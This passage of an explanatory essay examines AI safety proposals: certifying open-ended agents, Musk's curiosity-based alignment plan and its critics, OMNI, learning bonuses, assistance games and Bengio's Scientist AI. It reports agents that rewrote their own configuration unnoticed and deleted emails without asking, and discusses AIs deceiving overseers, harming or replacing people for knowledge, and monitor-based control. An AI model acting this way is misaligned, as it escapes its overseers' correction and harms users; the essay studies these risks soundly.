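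The ICML position paper *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of this problem. It uses the definition of open-endedness from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). An *open-ended* system keeps producing things, such as designs or discoveries, that are novel and learnable to an observer. They are novel if an observer who stops learning will always meet later products that are harder to predict, and learnable if seeing more of the system's history improves the observer's predictions. A television showing only static is not open-ended, because it offers nothing new to an observer who has learned that the static is random.

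Let Rₜ be the harm that an observer expects from a product, given what the observer knows at time *t*, and let ε be the most harm that is acceptable. A certificate issued at time *t* fails if there are later times t′ and t\*, with t\* after t′, such that

Rₜ(product at t′) ≤ ε and Rₜ(product at t\*) > ε

Suppose an inspector accepts a risk of up to 1% and estimates the risk at 0.2% for next month's designs and 3% for next year's. The inspector would approve next month's designs, but that is no reason to approve next year's.

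The formula defines a failure without proving that it will occur. Novelty makes later products harder to predict, but not necessarily more harmful. For example, a system could compose ever stranger music. Sheth and colleagues also state a version about alignment with human values, and acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone do not imply it. Both estimates are made at time *t*, so the inspector in the example can already see the later risk and could give the certificate an expiry date. The formula leaves out the worse case, in which the inspector also puts next year's risk at 0.2% and is wrong.

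The definition is also demanding, because it requires endless novelty. Hughes and colleagues report that the novelty of DeepMind's Adaptive Agent began to level off after about a month of training. But a system could change enough within that month that its certificate no longer applied, so the practical problem doesn't depend on endless novelty.

Sheth and colleagues rely on second-hand reports about OpenClaw agents for their evidence from deployed systems. One agent reportedly set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Another began deleting a user's emails after the software that condensed its memory dropped an instruction to ask first. The second agent lost a restriction rather than acquiring a new goal, but a test on each agent's first day could have missed both failures.

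Hughes and colleagues had taken a more hopeful view two years earlier. They divide open-ended discovery into four exchanges of knowledge: AI systems build on their own discoveries, people come to understand those discoveries, the systems learn from people, and people build on one another's work. Designers can add safeguards to each exchange, such as explanations that help people follow what the system has found. If people could no longer follow its discoveries, the system would no longer be learnable, and therefore no longer open-ended, from their point of view. Designers who want useful discoveries therefore have a reason besides safety to keep the system understandable. But people can learn to predict harmful products as well as harmless ones, so a learnable system is not necessarily safe.

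The two papers differ mainly in emphasis. Hughes and colleagues want research on safety and open-endedness to proceed together, while Sheth and colleagues want the risks examined before large-scale deployment. A harder question for both is whether safeguards can keep up with the system. People can't inspect everything a fast system produces, so Sheth and colleagues suggest automatic monitors that use little computing power and pass doubtful cases to more capable ones, limits on how much successive products may differ, and overseers that keep learning alongside the system. Those overseers would themselves need repeated testing. Hughes and colleagues accept that a process can be unsafe as a whole even if every part of it is safe.

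## Would an agent that values learning protect people?

If training produced an agent that valued learning for its own sake, its treatment of people would depend on what they could teach it. Elon Musk has argued that this would keep people safe. Critics reply that such an agent could find people fascinating and still treat them terribly, or lose interest in them and use their land for something else.

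### The argument from human interest

When Musk launched his AI company xAI in July 2023, he said he wanted its AI to be "maximally curious". Fortune (2023) quotes his theory that, to a *superintelligence* (an AI far more intelligent than people), "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He added that the other planets, the moons and the asteroids combined are probably less interesting than humanity. On this theory, an AI that wanted to understand the universe would want people in it.

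Musk gave a fuller version in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an agent that is curious about everything will also be curious about what becomes of humanity, and it can't find out if it has killed everyone. Killing everyone, he said, would gain it only a few more robots or solar cells, much like the ones it already had, and it would lose the information that only people could provide.

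A rough calculation supports him. The Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an agent that already collected the rest would increase its energy supply by only that fraction if it took the Earth's share. If it learned in proportion to its energy, it would learn more by leaving people alone, as long as they provided more than half a billionth of what it learned. Extinction is also irreversible, so an agent that is unsure how much people can teach it has a reason to wait.

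But this calculation applies to an agent that already controls the solar system. Early on, the Earth would be its only source of energy and materials, and the people living there could switch it off, so it would have much more to gain by pushing them aside.

Musk does not expect people to stay in charge, and told Patel that it would be foolish to assume anyone could control something vastly more intelligent. He named truth-seeking and curiosity as the most important principles for a safe AI in his October interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, according to Huxiu's Chinese digest of it, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He expected a superintelligence to watch people from a distance instead of ruling them, as people do with chimpanzees in a nature reserve.

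In December Musk gave another reason for an AI to keep people. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026) reports his suggestion that people, who are well adapted to the Earth, could serve as a safeguard if digital systems proved fragile. That would give the AI a reason to keep people even if they did not interest it, but only until it could build sturdier machines.

### More interesting than what?

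People may well be more interesting than rocks, but an agent that can rearrange matter could also make other things to study. Patel asked Musk why an AI wouldn't be more interested in whatever it could turn people into. Musk answered that variety matters as well as quantity, and that an AI would learn little from many copies of the same robot. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the AI could make its robots different from one another.

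Suppose an agent has four plots of land. It would learn 5 bits a day from a village. It would learn 20 from a laboratory full of artificial organisms, but only 10 from a second, 5 from a third and 2.5 from a fourth, because each repeats some of what the earlier ones showed. The agent does best with three laboratories and a village, as Musk's point about variety predicts, although this preserves only a village and not a civilisation. Now suppose it invents another kind of laboratory, from which it would learn the same amounts about a different subject. It would learn 60 bits a day from two laboratories of each kind, compared with at most 55 from any plan that keeps the village, so it would replace the village. People are safe only while the agent can't think of a better use for their land, and a superintelligence might think of many.

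Whether such an agent would protect people also depends on what "understanding the universe" means. Mowshowitz points out that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. The AI might destroy everything there, because it could then be certain that it knew every fact about what was left.

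These examples apply to some measures of learning but not to others. If ten people are each equally likely to be in any of 16 rooms, an agent needs 40 bits of information to know where everyone is. An agent that wants as little uncertainty as possible could remove the people and know the contents of the house from then on. An agent rewarded for information gain would learn 40 bits by looking, and more after the people moved, so it has a reason to keep them. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents differ in the same way. Musk's phrase could describe either goal.

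Alexander also warns that an AI might replace people with random noise, which is more complex than people by some formal definitions. An ideal information-seeker would not do this, because it learns nothing from noise.

### Being studied and faring well

Alexander objects that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but this rarely benefits the flies. An AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness. It might also let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

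A reward for information gain favours experiments of this kind. An agent that wanted to know how much children need schools would learn little by leaving every school open. It could learn much more by closing half of them at random, and the harm to the children would not reduce its reward. Medical researchers stop a trial when a treatment is clearly hurting patients, but this agent would have reason to stop only when it had little left to learn from the trial.

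Patel objected that people also try to understand the universe, yet they do not help chimpanzees to spread. Musk replied that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but instead set up protected zones for them. When Patel asked whether a protected zone was the best that people could hope for, Musk said that an AI with the right values would want human civilisation to expand. That answer relies on more than curiosity, and so does the chimpanzee example, since many people who protect chimpanzees also care whether they suffer.

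Patel's other counterexample was the scientists who made real discoveries while working for the Nazi or Soviet governments. Musk answered that people who are stuck in a system do not necessarily believe in it. This may excuse some of the scientists, but Patel's point still holds, because someone can be very good at finding the truth and have almost any view of how to treat people. An interest in truth doesn't guarantee honesty either. Musk said that an AI can't fool physics, so a rocket engine it designs either works or fails. Patel replied that the AI could still deceive the people who check its work.

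An agent might also study people without keeping them alive. Alexander suggests that it could dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles, and then run simulations, perhaps with citizens as crude as those in the computer game SimCity. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares similarly argue that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are an inefficient way to produce truths.

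A defender could reply that real people are the only perfectly accurate model of themselves, and that a simplified simulation leaves out the details that make them surprising. This reply is good if the agent wants to know exactly what people will do next, but weaker if it wants general principles, which biologists can learn about a species without following every member. The reply also gives the agent no reason to leave people free, because people in captivity are still real people.

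### When the agent has learned enough

Alexander recalls that scientists have occasionally raised colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. An agent rewarded for compression progress would move on from people in the same way once it had found every pattern in human life.

How soon this happens depends on whether people keep producing anything new. Suppose an agent has 100 bits left to learn about people, and each year it learns half of what remains. If it could use their land to learn 1 bit a year about something else, it would keep them for six years, because it would learn about 1.6 bits from them in the sixth year but only 0.8 in the seventh. If people did enough new things to add 2 bits a year, it would learn at least 2 bits from them every year and would never have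 reason to replace them.

Defenders can cite Herrmann and Schmidhuber, who suspect that discoveries about living things tend to uncover further puzzles. However, whether something is new depends on the learner. Noughts and crosses puzzles young children but bores most adults, and a superintelligence might find human history just as predictable. An agent that never lost interest could also be dangerous, because it would have reason to start revolutions if it learned more from them than from peaceful years.

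### Whose morality?

The best defence of Musk's plan is that the alternatives also have serious problems. In the 2023 statement that Alexander quotes, Musk said that anyone trying to program morality into an AI has to ask whose morality to use. Alexander sympathises with this concern. An AI that permanently adopted the values of San Francisco professionals in 2023 would be bad for people who reject those values, and it could prevent moral progress even for people who share them.

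Musk also worried that teaching an AI what is good also teaches it what is evil, so that a small disturbance could turn it from one to the other. Some researchers call this the *Waluigi effect*, after the villainous counterpart of the video game character Luigi. Alexander finds little evidence for it. He asked ChatGPT to praise a series of historical figures and then Hitler, and it refused to praise Hitler. If the effect were real, it could also turn a curious AI into one that preferred dull rocks to interesting people.

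Alexander's main reply is that Musk would still be choosing the AI's goal, but could not take the choice back. If Musk built an AI that followed his orders, he could order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. An AI whose only goal was to satisfy its curiosity would have no reason to stop. An obedient AI could also help people solve the remaining safety problems, while a curious one might find insects more interesting. Obedience has a weakness similar to that of programmed morality, since someone has to decide whose orders count. Alexander thinks many people might have AIs with different orders, which would leave power divided much as it is today.

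Musk has not relied on curiosity alone. He told Patel that he would remind Grok, xAI's model, to expand human consciousness. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) quotes him from the December interview as wanting to "imbue AI" with American values such as freedom of action and thought, which he acknowledged are not shared worldwide. Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a digest of the same interview, says he suggested that an AI could aim to maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. This goal is close to maximising human empowerment and would run into similar difficulties. It also raises his own question, because people disagree about how much freedom matters compared with safety or equality.

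Even if everyone agreed that an AI should be curious, designers would still have to make it curious. Alexander describes an AI that is curious about things that exist but not about things that don't exist yet. It would pass every test of curiosity in training but might later stop people from having children, because children would make the world more complicated. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise argue that training an AI to seek truth does not make it care about truth. They cite an incident in which Grok, instructed not to avoid well-supported politically incorrect claims, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The incident is good evidence that xAI could not reliably control Grok with instructions, but weak evidence about what a superintelligence with real curiosity would do.

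Musk concedes that an AI might not follow its mission. He claims only that a good outcome is more likely if the mission is to understand the universe. He also wants tools that trace an AI's mistakes to their source inside the network.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

If human values have to come in anyway, designers can choose where. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI*, bring them in through a language model. They observe that an agent guided only by learning progress might spend forever learning to arrange cutlery in slightly different ways. They doubt that any formula can define what is worth learning, but language models have learned from huge amounts of text in which people write about what interests or bores them. Their method chooses an agent's training tasks as follows:

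1. A program measures how quickly the agent's success rate on each task is changing, and gives more weight to tasks where it is changing faster.
2. A language model receives a list of what the agent can already do, and picks the tasks that people would find interesting to learn next.
3. The program multiplies the weight of every other task by 0.001.
4. It chooses tasks at random in proportion to their weights. The agent practises them and earns a reward for completing them.

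A boring task with a weight of 0.4 would normally come up four times as often as an interesting one with a weight of 0.1. After the third step, the boring task's weight is 0.0004, so the interesting task comes up 250 times as often as the boring one.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in three simulated worlds. In Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, they mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones and 1,023 that the agent always failed. The boring tasks were repetitions, such as collecting two or three pieces of wood instead of one. In BabyAI, the agent followed written instructions in a grid of small rooms, with 1,364 possible tasks. The third world was a realistic kitchen, where the language model GPT-4 generated new tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counts as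 learned if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time, or 60% in the kitchen.

| How the program chose tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks | Crafter, all tasks | BabyAI | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 4 | 2 |
| Learning progress and a language model | 14 | 82 | 8 | 13 |

The language model helped in every world, and in Crafter it did nearly as well as a perfect judge of which tasks the researchers considered interesting. But the researchers had made the boring tasks easy to recognise, and the average success rate over all BabyAI tasks was still below 1%. In the kitchen, the method that used only learning progress chose from randomly generated tasks, most of which were too hard, so part of the improvement there probably came from GPT-4 suggesting tasks the agent could do. Because the agents earned rewards for completing tasks,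 the experiments support using learning progress to choose exercises but do not test it as a final goal.

This method would help against an agent that fills the world with trivial variations, since a language model would probably rate the thousandth arrangement of forks as uninteresting. It would not help much against an agent that harms the people it studies. People write a great deal about wars, murders and shipwrecks, so a good model of human interest might rate a famine as more interesting than a quiet harvest. The method also reintroduces human tastes, both those of everyone whose writing the language model learned from and those of the researchers who tell it what to look for.

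### Keeping learning below another goal

Designers could instead give the agent a main goal, such as human welfare, and add a small bonus for learning:

total reward = progress on the main goal + *w* × information gained

For example, a hospital robot might value a patient's recovery at 10 points and each bit of information it learns at *w* points. It can treat her now, or let her die and learn 30 bits about the untreated disease. It treats her if 10 is greater than 30*w*, so *w* must be below 1/3. If it could learn 3 million bits instead, *w* would have to be below 1/300,000. No fixed weight above zero is small enough to protect the patient in every case.

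One remedy is to cap the total bonus below the value of a life, but the robot then gets no reward for learning once it reaches the cap. Another is to use the bonus only to choose between plans that are equally good for the main goal, but exact ties are rare, so the bonus would hardly ever matter. Weighted compression progress would not solve the problem either, because a disease is an important subject and would get a high weight.

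The simplest remedy is to remove the bonus for learning after training. A chess program whose goal is to win needs no separate reward for keeping its queen, because it can work out that losing the queen usually loses the game. Similarly, a capable robot whose goal is its patients' recovery would study diseases because that helps it treat them, and it would not prolong a disease out of curiosity. However, training may have given the robot a goal of learning for its own sake that remains after the bonus ends.

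Making welfare the main goal answers the objections about suffering and fading interest, because the patient matters to the robot even when she has nothing left to teach it. But designers then have to define welfare and decide how much each part of it counts, which is the choice Musk hoped to avoid.

### Learning what people want

The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues propose *assistance games*, in which a person and a machine receive the same score, based on how well the outcome satisfies the person's preferences. Only the person knows those preferences at the start, so the machine has to learn about them by watching and asking.

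Take a gardening robot that thinks there is a 70% chance its owner wants an old hedge cut down. Cutting it is worth 10 points if she does and −20 if she doesn't, and leaving it is worth 0. The robot's options are

cut without asking: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

ask first: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

so it asks. The same calculation gives it a reason to leave its off switch alone. If its owner reaches for the switch, she probably knows something about her wishes that the robot doesn't, and it will do better by her preferences if it lets her stop it.

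This restraint depends on how reliably the owner answers and on what the robot believes. If she answered at random, asking would be worth only 0.5 points, and the robot would cut the hedge without asking. If it were 99% sure that she wanted the hedge gone, asking would add only 0.2 points, which might not be worth the interruption. Like a pure learner, the robot becomes less curious about her as it learns, but it goes on serving her afterwards. However, if it never considered that she might want the hedge for the birds that nest in it, it could become certain of a false explanation of her behaviour and stop listening to her.

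Assistance games answer more of the objections than a learning bonus does. The machine is scored on how well it satisfies people's preferences, so an experiment that hurts people lowers its score however much it teaches, and so does replacing them with something more interesting. Learning is useful only as a means to that goal, so this is an application of the instrumental claim in which the machine learns about what people want. Designers still have to choose whose preferences count and what to do when they conflict. They also have to decide what behaviour reveals about people's wishes, since a smoker who buys cigarettes every day may want help to stop.

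### Understanding without acting

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, proposes a *Scientist AI*, which would try to understand the world without having goals in it. One part of the system generates theories that could explain the available data and estimates how probable each is. Another uses those theories to answer questions and gives a probability for each answer. A Scientist AI has the model from Schmidhuber's two-part design but not the controller, so it does not choose experiments or collect telescopes in order to learn more.

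A system that worked this way would avoid most of the dangers in Alexander's examples, since they all involve an AI that acts on its curiosity. Bengio also wants to use it as a guard on AI agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate was too high.

The proposal gives up some learning in return. A scientist who can only read other people's results learns more slowly than one who can run the decisive experiment, so people would have to choose and perform the experiments themselves. The proposal also doesn't protect people from one another, because an accurate answer about a virus could help someone make a weapon. A user could also turn the system into an agent by writing a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action that would best achieve some goal and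 then carries out that action.

Training could also reintroduce goals. Suppose the system's score depends on whether its forecasts come true, and it forecasts that a bank will fail. If customers read the forecast and withdraw their money, the bank may fail because of it. Training on such results could favour self-fulfilling forecasts, and the system would then be influencing the world. Designers would have to score it without giving credit for the effects of its own answers.

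People would also have to define harm and choose how likely it must be before the guard blocks an action. If the limit were 1%, the guard would stop a surgical robot from performing an operation that kills one patient in 50, even if every patient would die without it. To prevent that mistake, someone would have to judge which risks are worth taking and who may accept them on the patient's behalf.
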